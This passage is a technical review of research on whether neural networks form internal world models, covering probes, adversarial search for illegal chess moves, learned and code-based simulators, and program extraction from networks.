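Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the way coordinates are split into tokens. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate starts as a random vector, so the network has to learn that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. In the published network, a linear probe could recover coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circle became four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't place the planet accurately will struggle to compute its distance from the Sun, let alone the force.

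They therefore trained new transformers on plain coordinates. At first small errors built up until planets fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity, but adding noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. The networks then predicted orbits better than networks with tokens did. What they represented internally depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Positions available | R², force | R², shape of the ellipse |
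|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The result for two positions makes sense. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute a to predict the curve. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and predict the next position from that. Liu and colleagues found that this gives better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate predictions therefore favours Kepler's solution when the network is given enough past positions. Such a network is an orrery on Andreas's scale, and it would not help predict the motion after a rocket burn.

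The researchers used a single fixed Sun in their experiments, so its mass did not vary. They read the force from the networks' activations and did not fine-tune the networks to predict it. They showed that a transformer can represent Newton's gravitational force, but this is not evidence that it would use that representation on a new task.

### Lattice and Othello

The lattice experiment used the line from the example above, with two to five positions and a third move for staying put. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on it, along with four networks that carry a running summary from one token to the next (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). All five always ranked a legal move first. Their probe scores were high with few positions but dropped as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer scored lowest (0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB) and the LSTM scored highest (0.78 and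 0.92). According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the networks' ability "faded fast" as the examples became more complex, although even a line with five positions is simple.

Two random Othello games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well on the test just by checking which moves occurred. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all rearrange the same ten moves. The results therefore cover only this small part of the early game.

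The table compares networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained ones of the same design, which learned the new tasks from scratch. The last two columns show accuracy on a separate task, deciding which colour has more discs.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75.5% | 79.2% |
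| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 81.6% | 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 82.1% | 97.0% |

The trained networks ranked a legal move first at least 99.2% of the time (the paper's main text gives about 90%). But their probe scores are mediocre, and the trained transformer does worse than the untrained one.

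### Two boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. To test this, they split D-IB into two scores, one for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and one for pairs whose legal moves differ. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, and Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, both in Othello and on the line. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right legal moves.

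*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* isolated the part of the training signal that rewards features for helping with the next move, and found that this part produces the grouping of boards with the same legal moves. Those boards may also look alike in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

Two Othello boards might differ only in the disc on B1, which is white on one and black on the other. On both boards, A1 is white, C1 is empty, and it is Black's turn. Black can't capture anything along this row by playing C1. If B1 is white, there is no black disc at the far end, and if B1 is black, there is no white disc next to C1 to trap. If B1 makes no difference along any other line either, Black has the same legal moves on both boards, and a network can treat the boards as identical and still predict those moves perfectly.

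Now Black plays in the opposite corner. White can capture B1 by playing C1 if B1 is black, but C1 captures nothing along this row if B1 is white. A network that keeps only the merged state can't distinguish these cases. In ordinary prediction, it can still work out B1 once B1 matters, because it processes the whole list of moves again. A simulator has to pass the state on to the next step, so it can't leave out a disc just because that disc doesn't matter yet. A network with only the merged state would also give the wrong answer if asked who owns the edge.

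### Do the scores predict later performance?

The researchers trained the same networks on three new tasks: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. They combined the probe scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reported that its correlations with accuracy were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They concluded from these correlations that networks with better probe scores transfer better.

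However, these correlations are unsigned. When calculated from the ten networks' published scores, they are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with *lower* accuracy. One reason is the untrained RNN, whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network has a ratio above 5. But the correlations stay negative without it. R-IB on its own correlates positively with accuracy, between about 0.5 and 0.8 depending on the task.

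The simpler comparison in the table is more informative. Training on Othello moves raised accuracy for every design on all three tasks. The transformer gained the most, even though the training did not improve its probe scores. It had learned something about the board that helped with new tasks but that the probe did not detect.

### What fine-tuning can miss or disturb

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may damage the world model it is supposed to test. The Othello transformer's results depended on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples it scored 0.86 for R-IB and 0.36 for D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. A network that used the board would give matching histories the same answer however many examples it had seen. This one apparently learned more histories individually as the number of examples grew. Longer fine-tuning doesn't seem to be the problem, since the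 transformer's scores barely changed between 50 and 500 updates, but the first few updates could already have done some damage.

A network may also have a good world model that fine-tuning fails to use. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometric question, such as finding distances and angles, about 5,075 real cities. The network was never given coordinates, but its activations contained a clear world map. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them.

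After fine-tuning on angle questions about the new cities, the network could also use those cities in other kinds of question, but after fine-tuning on distance questions it could not. Mixing distance questions with another kind often gave worse results than leaving them out, and it made the errors in the new cities' coordinates nearly ten times as large. A network that had these Atlantic cities in its original training placed them as well as any others, so their location did not cause the problem. Park suspects that fine-tuning on distance questions stores the new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks do not use.

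A network that scores low on the inductive bias probe may still have a world model that can be read. Someone who wants to know which colour has more discs can decode the board with linear probes and count them, without changing the network. The low score matters more to someone who hopes to add new places or rules by fine-tuning, since Park's network had an excellent map and still put the new cities in the wrong place.

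Tests without fine-tuning avoid this difficulty, and they can also reveal inaccurate dynamics in a model that performs well. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) kept the weights of three leading learned simulators fixed and compared their predicted states with the actual ones in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two of the three could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps.

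## Searching for failures, and checking that the readable board drives the moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026), András Balogh and Márk Jelasity of the University of Szeged search for failures that a high average score can hide. Their program plays chess as White against a network, choosing legal moves that are likely to draw an illegal reply. They also test whether the board that a probe reads affects the network's moves, and their result seems to contradict the successful edits of 2023 and 2024.

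### What soundness requires

Let s be a list of moves, W(s) the set of moves that the rules allow next, and m(s) the move that the network picks. The network is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every valid list s after which at least one move is possible. In the main experiments, the network always picks its most probable token at each step.

Soundness is in one way a weaker condition than coherence. A network that could identify only one legal move in each position would still be sound. But the condition has to hold after every valid game, including games that no sensible player would produce.

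Balogh and Jelasity aim only for soundness, meaning that a network produces only valid sequences, because learning the exact set of valid sequences isn't possible in general. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner can't always recover such a set from examples, even when a finite automaton describes it. Soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions. It is also convenient to test because one counterexample disproves it, so the researchers need no probability threshold to decide which moves a network "accepts", and the rules don't have to form a finite automaton. However, a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that the network is sound.

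### How the attacker chooses a move

A legal move can lead a network into an illegal reply without any deep plan. Suppose a game opens with pawn to e4, pawn to e5, knight to f3, knight to c6, pawn to d4 and pawn to d6. If White makes a quiet move such as pawn to a3, Black's knight can legally capture the pawn on d4. If White plays bishop to b5 instead, the knight can't legally move, because it is the only piece between the bishop and Black's king. A network that gives the capture a high probability in both cases will break the rules after the bishop move.

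The strongest attack looks for such moves one step ahead. For each legal move a, it computes how probable the network finds each illegal reply b, and it plays

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

where M is the network's probability. If three moves lead to illegal replies with probabilities of 0.1%, 4% and 12%, the attacker plays the third. The network will probably still answer legally, but the attacker repeats the search on its next turn, and wins once an illegal reply becomes the network's top choice.

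The other attacks are simpler:

- Worst probed board: play the move after which a probe's reading of the board is furthest from the truth.
- Least likely move: play the legal move that the network considers least probable. Vafa and colleagues used this for their adversarial detours in Manhattan.
- Random move: play any legal move.
- Most likely move: play the legal move that the network itself would choose for White. This is a control, since it steers the game towards what the network expects.

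All of them need a program that implements the rules of chess. The strongest is also slow. It took 29 seconds per game against a network trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, compared with 1.5 seconds for the least likely move.

### Twenty-four networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each transformer has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish plays White, and 16 million human games from Lichess, the same source Karvonen used. No training game is longer than 150 moves, counting both players' moves.

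The first objective is the usual one, predicting the next token. In well-played games, illegal moves and bad moves are both rare, so this objective does little to teach the network the difference. The second objective therefore uses all the legal options as the target instead of the move played. The network must spread its probability evenly over the squares that hold a movable piece, and then evenly over that piece's legal destinations. The other two objectives each add a linear board probe to one of these and train it together with the network, which rewards the network for making its board readable.

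The networks trained on the largest collections of random, Stockfish and human games made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on unseen test games. The researchers then started 1,000 games against each network, using a different ten-move opening from its training data for each game.

The table shows how often each way of choosing White's moves led networks trained on next-token prediction to break a rule. For the last column, the researchers replaced the familiar openings with 60 random legal moves.

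| White's moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| Worst probed board | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Least likely move | 51.6% | about 6% | 37.4% |
| Random move | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Most likely move | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 networks is sound. The gap between the first row and the others shows how much the failure rate depends on the attacker. Someone who tried only the least likely moves on the human-game network would have found a failure in roughly one game in fifteen.

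Searching many positions can make a rare error easy to find. The strongest attack on the network trained on 10 million random games lasted an average of 52 moves, 26 of them White's. If White has about 30 legal moves each time, the attacker examines about 780 positions. On test games, that network makes an illegal move about 0.14% of the time. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a search of 780 positions would find at least one 66% of the time (1 − 0.9986⁷⁸⁰). The attack succeeded 97% of the time, so it probably also steers the game towards positions where errors are more common.

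The failures also occur when the networks sample from their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one. With this sampling, the strongest attack still succeeded 95.8% of the time on the random-game network, and its success rate on the human-game network rose to 65.4%. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the attack finds whole regions where the network is weak, rather than isolated errors. They also trained 24 networks with the Llama architecture, and these were even less sound.

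### What goes wrong

A violation can be an illegal move or a false ending, in which the network outputs the end-of-game token while the game is still going. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack produced illegal moves in 44.5% of games and false endings in 50.2%. Every random training game ends by the rules, so the network can't have copied the false endings from its data.

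About 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because a player resigns after a blunder. The human-game network's false endings break the rules of chess, but they may be fair predictions of what people do. When White played the moves to which this network gave the highest probability, the network falsely ended 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%. The false endings would still mislead a planner that needs to know what happens next.

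The illegal moves rarely show that the network has the wrong board. Balogh and Jelasity sorted them into types and counted only two as clear signs that the network has lost track of the position: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. Two other types were among the most common errors in every network. One was moving a piece that could not move because it was blocked or had to stay and protect the king. The other was a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and putting a king next to the other king. A network could make all of these errors with a perfect board. The strongest attack produced more errors of rule knowledge than the weaker attacks did. An inspector who checked only the board might therefore see nothing wrong before the network breaks a rule.

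### Beyond move 150

Many networks became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest they had seen in training. The effect was strongest in networks trained on large datasets to match the full set of legal moves. One of these, trained on the human games, broke the rules in 91.4% of games against random moves, but its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the ten-move opening. Illegal moves and false endings account for the failures in only 16.7% of its games. The paper does not explain the other failures, which were probably malformed moves after move 150, such as a destination square with no starting square.

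Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the networks have no abstract board representation independent of game length. A less drastic explanation is that untrained position vectors may be disrupting networks that otherwise track the board well. This type of transformer adds a separate learned vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game were never trained. The Llama networks encode positions differently, and some of them, mainly those trained to match all legal moves, kept making legal moves past that length.

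Either way, the simulator stops working at a certain move number. Dropping the oldest moves would not fix this, because these networks, unlike a chess program, need the whole list of moves.

### Why random training data looks worse here

Networks trained on random data did very well in the coherence tests. The taxi network trained on random walks and the Othello network trained on random games both handled detours that severely hurt the performance of networks trained on purposeful sequences. Here, by contrast, the network trained on random chess games fails 97% of the time, compared with 39% for the one trained on human games.

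One reason is that soundness depends only on the network's top choice. After training on random games, a network should give each legal move a similar probability. With 30 legal moves, that is about 3.3% each, so an illegal move with 4% would rank first. A network trained on good games may put half its probability on one strong move, and an illegal move would need more than that to rank first. The coherence tests cover every continuation to which the network gives a non-negligible probability, so concentrating probability on a few moves hurts its results. When Balogh and Jelasity counted every move with a probability of at least 1%, the networks trained on random games matched the true set of legal moves better, which fits this explanation.

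For the human games, training networks to spread their probability evenly over legal moves raised the share of legal moves on test games from 99.85% to 99.98%. But when White played the moves to which each network gave the highest probability, the share of games with an illegal reply also rose, from 3.0% to 34.1%. These games were longer, averaging 120 moves instead of 85, but that difference seems too small to explain a tenfold increase.

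A network that plays well also tends to win sooner, which gives it fewer chances to make an error. Against random moves, games with the human-game network lasted 50 moves on average and only 10.7% ended in a violation, so the network presumably won most of the others quickly. Games with the network trained on 10 million random games lasted 107 moves on average. If we count only illegal moves and false endings, the human-game network made about one error in 350 replies and the random-game network about one in 210. By this rough measure, the error rates differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of six in the table.

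The human-game network also resists attack better after familiar openings. The strongest attack succeeded about 39% of the time after openings from the network's training data, but 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. According to Balogh and Jelasity, the network tends to pull a game back towards the kind of position it was trained on, which made it look sound. Karvonen's skill probe suggests another partial explanation: random openings make a network predict weak play, so it should spread its probability over more moves.

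The Othello network trained on random games might also fail under the stronger attack. Vafa and colleagues tested it with random detours, which are among the weaker attacks in chess. But chess is much harder to learn from random games, and training on more of them did help. Random moves succeeded against the network trained on 500,000 games 95% of the time, and against the one trained on 10 million games 67% of the time. The strongest attack succeeded almost every time against both, but needed an average of 52 moves against the network trained on more games, compared with 21 against the other.

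### Attacking the board does little to the moves

If a network chose its moves using the board that a probe reads, corrupting that board should produce illegal moves. The worst-probed-board attack did corrupt the board, since the probes made more errors than on ordinary test games. Yet it was less effective than random play at producing illegal moves, on the network trained on 10 million random games (54.1% against 67.3%) and on the human-game network (about 6% against 10.7%).

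Training a network to make its board readable barely helped either. In the table, "pieces read correctly" excludes empty squares that the probe also reads as empty, since these are easy.

| Network, trained to predict the next token | Squares read correctly | Pieces read correctly | Legal moves on test games | Success of strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 95.5% | 88.1% | 99.86% | 97.2% |
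| Random games, with board probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.85% | 97.6% |
| Human games | 97.0% | 91.8% | 99.85% | about 39% |
| Human games, with board probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.83% | about 35% |

Joint training made the board almost perfectly readable but barely changed the moves. This should worry anyone who hopes to make a network transparent by rewarding it for readable internal representations. Joint training did help somewhat in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random opening moves, random play by White made the ordinary human-game network fail in 49.5% of games and the jointly trained one in 34.3%. For the strongest attack, the figures were 86.4% and 79.7%.

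Balogh and Jelasity also compared gradients with respect to the vector after the last layer, which both the board probe and the move prediction take as input. They computed the direction in which a small change to this vector would most increase the error of the board reading, and the direction that would most increase the error of the move prediction. Averaged over 10,000 games, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0 and about 0.03 for all 24 networks, so they were almost at right angles. The researchers conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the vector.

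This is weaker evidence than it looks, especially for next-token training, where g_M points away from the move actually played. In a random game, the board does not determine which legal move that was, so even a network that used its board for everything might have orthogonal gradients. The objective that targets all legal moves avoids this problem, and its gradients were almost orthogonal too. But an average near zero could come from positive and negative values that cancel out.

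The last test measures what share of the illegal moves made under the board attack would have been legal on the probed board. A wrong board could explain those mistakes. For next-token training, the share was 14.4% on the 10 million random games and 19.3% on the human games. With a jointly trained probe, it fell to 5.1% and 2.3%. (The paper's running text describes this ratio the other way round, but this report follows the table's caption, which fits the paper's conclusion.) So most of these moves were illegal on both the true board and the probed one. With the small datasets, the share ranged from 25.8% to 57.5%, so errors in the board itself could explain much more of the illegal play.

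Because the board read from a network doesn't share all the errors in the network's moves, a program that knows the rules could use that board to check each proposed move. On the jointly trained human-game network, this check would have caught 97.7% of the illegal moves in this test.

### Last-layer probes and middle-layer edits

According to the paper's abstract, the probed boards have no causal role in next-token prediction in most of the networks. Yet Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Karvonen had all edited boards and seen the moves change to match. In Karvonen's best chess result, 92% of moves were legal on the edited board.

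The two sets of experiments worked on different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the vector after the last layer. Karvonen's best edits to his 16-layer network left at least the last two layers unedited. His single-layer edits worked best in the middle of the network and did almost nothing in the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, even though probes could read the board in the last layers.

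A last-layer board is unlikely to decide the moves. After that layer, the network does little more than take a weighted sum of the vector to get the probabilities, and a weighted sum can't apply most of the rules. In Othello, for example, a move may be legal if it traps a disc to the left or if it traps one to the right. Each option requires both an opponent's disc next to the square and one's own disc beyond it. No weighted sum of these four conditions gives the right answer in every case, for the same reason that a linear probe can't work out colour from ownership and turn. The network therefore has to compute the legal moves in earlier layers. The board may remain in the residual stream at the end only because nothing has erased it.

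Attention patterns in Othello support this. Hazineh and colleagues classified the attention heads in their 8-layer network by what they attend to. Heads that attend to one player's moves, which the network needs to work out who owns each disc, made up about 87% of the sixth layer but only 22% of the seventh. The researchers suggest that the network has largely finished computing the board by the fifth layer, and that this is why edits at later layers fail.

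The results therefore don't directly contradict each other. The chess attacks show that a probe's accuracy at the last layer is weak evidence that the network uses the board. An inspector who chooses that layer because the probe scores well there could be reading a leftover representation that doesn't affect the moves. Supporting the stronger claim that the board has no causal role anywhere in the network would require tests on the middle layers.

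The comparison is also harder because Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, while Karvonen separated positions by whose turn it was. Balogh and Jelasity's separately trained probes misread about one piece in ten, so the board attack on those networks may have exploited flaws in the probe and left the network's own board intact. Probe errors can't fully explain why the attack was weak, though, because it was just as weak on networks with a jointly trained and almost perfect probe.

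The best place to look for the activations that drive a model's moves can be a late layer rather than a middle one. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a 28-layer language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its choices. For each of 100 pairs of slightly different boards with different best moves, the researchers ran the model on one board and replaced its activations at the answer position with those from the other. With the replacement at layer 25, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without it. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

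The paper concludes that the model decodes the board into a move in its late layers, and that the replacement carries over the content of the other board. But the replacement might carry over only the finished choice. In the control, activations from an unrelated board produced the expected move 12 times in 100. This result fits both explanations, because an unrelated board would bring its own best move with it. The middle-layer result is also ambiguous. The model may hold the board at the tokens that describe it and bring the information to the answer position only near the end, in which case the middle-layer replacement would have had nothing to transfer.

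### An experiment that would decide it

The most direct way to settle the question is to repeat the earlier edits on the networks that failed under attack. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *chess-models*, have published all 48 networks, including the Llama versions, together with 24 board probes, so other researchers could do this without training a chess network. It would take four steps:

1. Train new probes on each of the 12 layers, with pieces labelled by whose turn it is, and a second set to check the edits independently.

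2. Edit one layer at a time, and then several together. Use only edits that change which moves are legal, as Lee and colleagues did in Othello, and fix the strength in advance. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control.

3. Measure how many of the network's moves are legal on the edited board, and use the second set of probes to see whether the other pieces stayed in place.

4. Return to the games in which the attacker won, and read the middle-layer board just before the illegal move. Where it is wrong, correct it and see whether the network now makes a legal move.

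If edits work in the middle layers and fail in the last, as in Karvonen's network, then the board drives the moves and Balogh and Jelasity's probes read it from too late a layer. If edits fail at every layer, these networks choose their moves in some other way, and the earlier successes don't carry over even to a similar network trained on much the same human games.

The fourth step could give a different result from the third. A network might use its board in ordinary positions but still make an illegal move under attack because it misapplies a rule to a correct board. The types of error in the attacked games suggest that this happens often. Editing the board would not prevent these illegal moves. That would require repairs to the thousands of small rules that turn a board into a move.

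## Using a separate simulator, or turning the network's model into one

An engineer who can't repair a network's rules can use a separate simulator alongside it. They can write the simulator by hand, train a second network to imitate the environment, or have a language model write the code. They may also be able to extract a program from the network itself and run that. The table compares these options with reading the network through probes, on the five jobs a stand-in for a simulator has to do.

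| Option | Report the state | Accept an edit | Update correctly | Cope with unfamiliar situations | Drive the system's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | yes | yes | yes, if the rules are complete | yes, where the rules hold | only if the system plans with them |
| Learned module, such as MuZero's | not without probes | not without probes | for a few steps | poorly | yes |
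| Code from a language model | yes | yes | often, but rare rules may be missing | where the code is right | only if the system plans with it |
| Program extracted from a network | yes | yes | as well as the network does | as well as the network does | matches them, if the extraction is exact |
| Network read with probes | mostly | for the next move | no readable rule | fails under a deliberate search | partly |

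### Rules written by hand

Where people know all the rules, a hand-written simulator is hard to beat. Its variables have names, a user can change any of them, and its tenth update is as reliable as its first. Hand-written simulators also work for small parts of everyday life. *SIMMER* (2026) describes a kitchen simulator in which each action has preconditions and effects on the objects involved. Each object has fixed properties, such as being a source of heat, as well as a location and states that can change. A program runs a language model's plan through these rules step by step and reports both immediate failures and latent ones, which the usual measures of plan quality miss.

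Such a simulator follows its rules exactly, but the rules may not match reality. Yang (2026) points out in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that robots trained in hand-coded simulators often do worse in reality, because real images and physics differ from the simulated ones. In science, simulations can diverge from experiments because of complications that nobody modelled.

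A simulator that a network doesn't use also reveals nothing about the network. AlphaZero searches with its built-in rules, so they affect every move it makes. But if a network chooses its actions without a simulator, an inspector can use one to check what those actions would do, but not to find out how the network represents the situation. If the network represents a closed road as open, a simulator that starts from the true state won't help predict the network's next turn.

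### A module that learns the environment

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns its own simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it with three functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program has observed, such as a chess position, into a vector s⁰. The function g takes a vector and an action and returns the next vector and a reward, so it has the form of an update rule. The function f takes any of these vectors and estimates how promising each action is (p) and how well the game will go (v).

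The vectors don't have to describe the board, however. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that training teaches the module to predict rewards, values and the actions that MuZero's search favors, but never compares sᵏ with the true next position. Two chess positions with the same value and the same best moves can therefore share a vector, much as the Othello networks tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. But an inspector would need probes to find the queen, and the vector might not contain the queen's position at all. Edits might work better than in a transformer, because the module's later states depend on the past only through the current vector, so no earlier positions could restore what someone had changed.

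He and colleagues tested how accurately the module predicts reward in three simple environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the video game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents in each. For many short sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the module predicted with the total the real environment gave. Errors were close to zero for the shortest sequences but grew steadily over the five or ten steps it was trained to predict. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

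They then let a planner search the module freely, without MuZero's usual preference for familiar actions. This worked somewhat in the pole task, though far less well than the same search with the true simulator, and failed completely in the other two environments. MuZero's normal search avoids much of the problem by staying close to actions for which the module is accurate, but that doesn't help an inspector who asks about actions the agent would never take. These experiments didn't include board games, so MuZero's modules for chess and Go may be better.

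Training can tie the vectors more closely to real observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an extension called EfficientZero, which adds the penalty (zₜ₊₁ − g(zₜ, aₜ))², where zₜ₊₁ is the vector computed from the next real observation. This trains the module to predict its own later vectors, but the numbers in those vectors still have no labels.

### Code written by a language model

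A language model can write a simulator as an ordinary program, which people can then read and edit. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, did this for ten games with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025:

1. Give the model the rules in plain language and records of five games.

2. Ask it for Python functions that return the legal moves, the next state, what each player can see, and the payoffs.

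3. Turn each recorded move into a test. Send the error messages back to the model until the program passes every test or the budget runs out.

4. Let a standard search program plan with the finished code.

The method produced correct simulators every time for the five games without hidden information, including two that the researchers had invented. The other five games have hidden information, such as an opponent's cards, so a planner also needs a function that guesses a possible hidden history from what a player has seen. The table gives the accuracy of the simulator and this function on new games.

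| Game | Next state | Guessing the hidden history | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | 6 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 23 |
| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | 500 |

The paper's text gives 79% for the next state in gin rummy. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages and many special cases. Newer models may well manage it. In nine of the ten games, searching with the generated code did at least as well as having Gemini choose the moves directly, although in gin rummy this was partly because Gemini played very badly.

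A simulator written as correct code doesn't become less accurate over a long plan. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a preprint led by a company that develops such simulators, the generated programs made no errors in 24 test runs of 20 steps each. A language model that predicted each state directly made at least one error in every run. The three test worlds were small, and the researchers had written their true rules themselves.

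The approach also suits settings with many objects but few kinds of action. For household tasks, the method in *TESS* (2026) needs only one generated function per type of action, plus a check of whether the action is possible. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) aims to generate game simulators with much smaller language models.

### A simulator that passes every test and still loses

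Tests on random games can miss a rule that rarely matters in random play but often matters in good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) adds such a rule, a tiebreak, to a small board game. The tiebreak decides about 2.5% of random games but roughly half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the tiebreak agreed with the true rules on every sampled move, and on more than 98% of the states a planner visited. Yet a planner using this simulator scored 0.404 against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 0.495 in an equal match.

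He expresses the expected harm as

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

where N is the number of random games in the test. Here the play cost is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091. A test of 20 games misses the tiebreak 60% of the time (0.975²⁰), so the expected harm is about 0.055. With 100 games, the chance of missing it falls to 8%. Five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, would miss such a rule 88% of the time.

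Lehrach and colleagues gave their model the complete rules, which makes an omission much less likely. Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the description. Models of the GPT-5 family encoded the rules they had received but never worked out the missing one, even when given more examples or examples chosen to show it. This is one author's preprint about a game designed to be difficult for models. If the result holds more widely, a language model can program the simulator, but people still have to find out the rules.

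Choosing the tests more carefully helps. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which generates simulators for video games, makes sure the examples for Montezuma's Revenge include rare interactions such as swinging on a rope. This requires someone to know which rare interactions matter.

### Extracting a program from the network

Extraction starts from what the network has learned, so it doesn't require anyone to know the rules. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) recover a finite automaton by querying a recurrent network, which carries a vector from one token to the next. They trained their networks to accept or reject sequences.

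Their method builds on L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether the network accepts a given sequence, which the researchers answer by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton behaves exactly like the network. Nobody can answer that directly, so the researchers build another, rougher automaton by grouping the network's vectors, and look for a sequence on which the two automata differ. They then run the network on that sequence to see which automaton is wrong. If the proposed one is wrong, they give L* the sequence as a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, they split one of its groups. The process stops when the automata agree, though both could still differ from the network.

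For 36 of 54 networks trained on small random languages, L* recovered the exact automaton behind the training data. For networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, each new counterexample added one more level of nesting to the extracted automaton, which reached a depth of eight before time ran out. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, although a program with a counter easily can.

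Another network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on both its training and test data. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that matched the network hardly better than chance, and the next step ran out of time. The network had apparently learned something much more complicated than the rule for email addresses. Extraction exposed the network's errors but didn't produce a usable simulator.

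In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extract Python programs instead. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and checks whether its vectors fall into clusters that could represent bits or whole numbers. It then searches for short formulas that connect these values.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The extracted program uses the addition method taught in school. It takes the next digit of each number and the current carry, writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. The researchers could then prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than those in the tests. Such a proof would give an inspector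 soundness, but only for the program, not for the network it came from.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer the program from examples, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS often solved one version of a task but failed on a slightly harder one. For example, it found the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, and addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4. It also failed on balanced parentheses. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries into the table of state changes, so the search for an exact formula failed. In other cases, the network used continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

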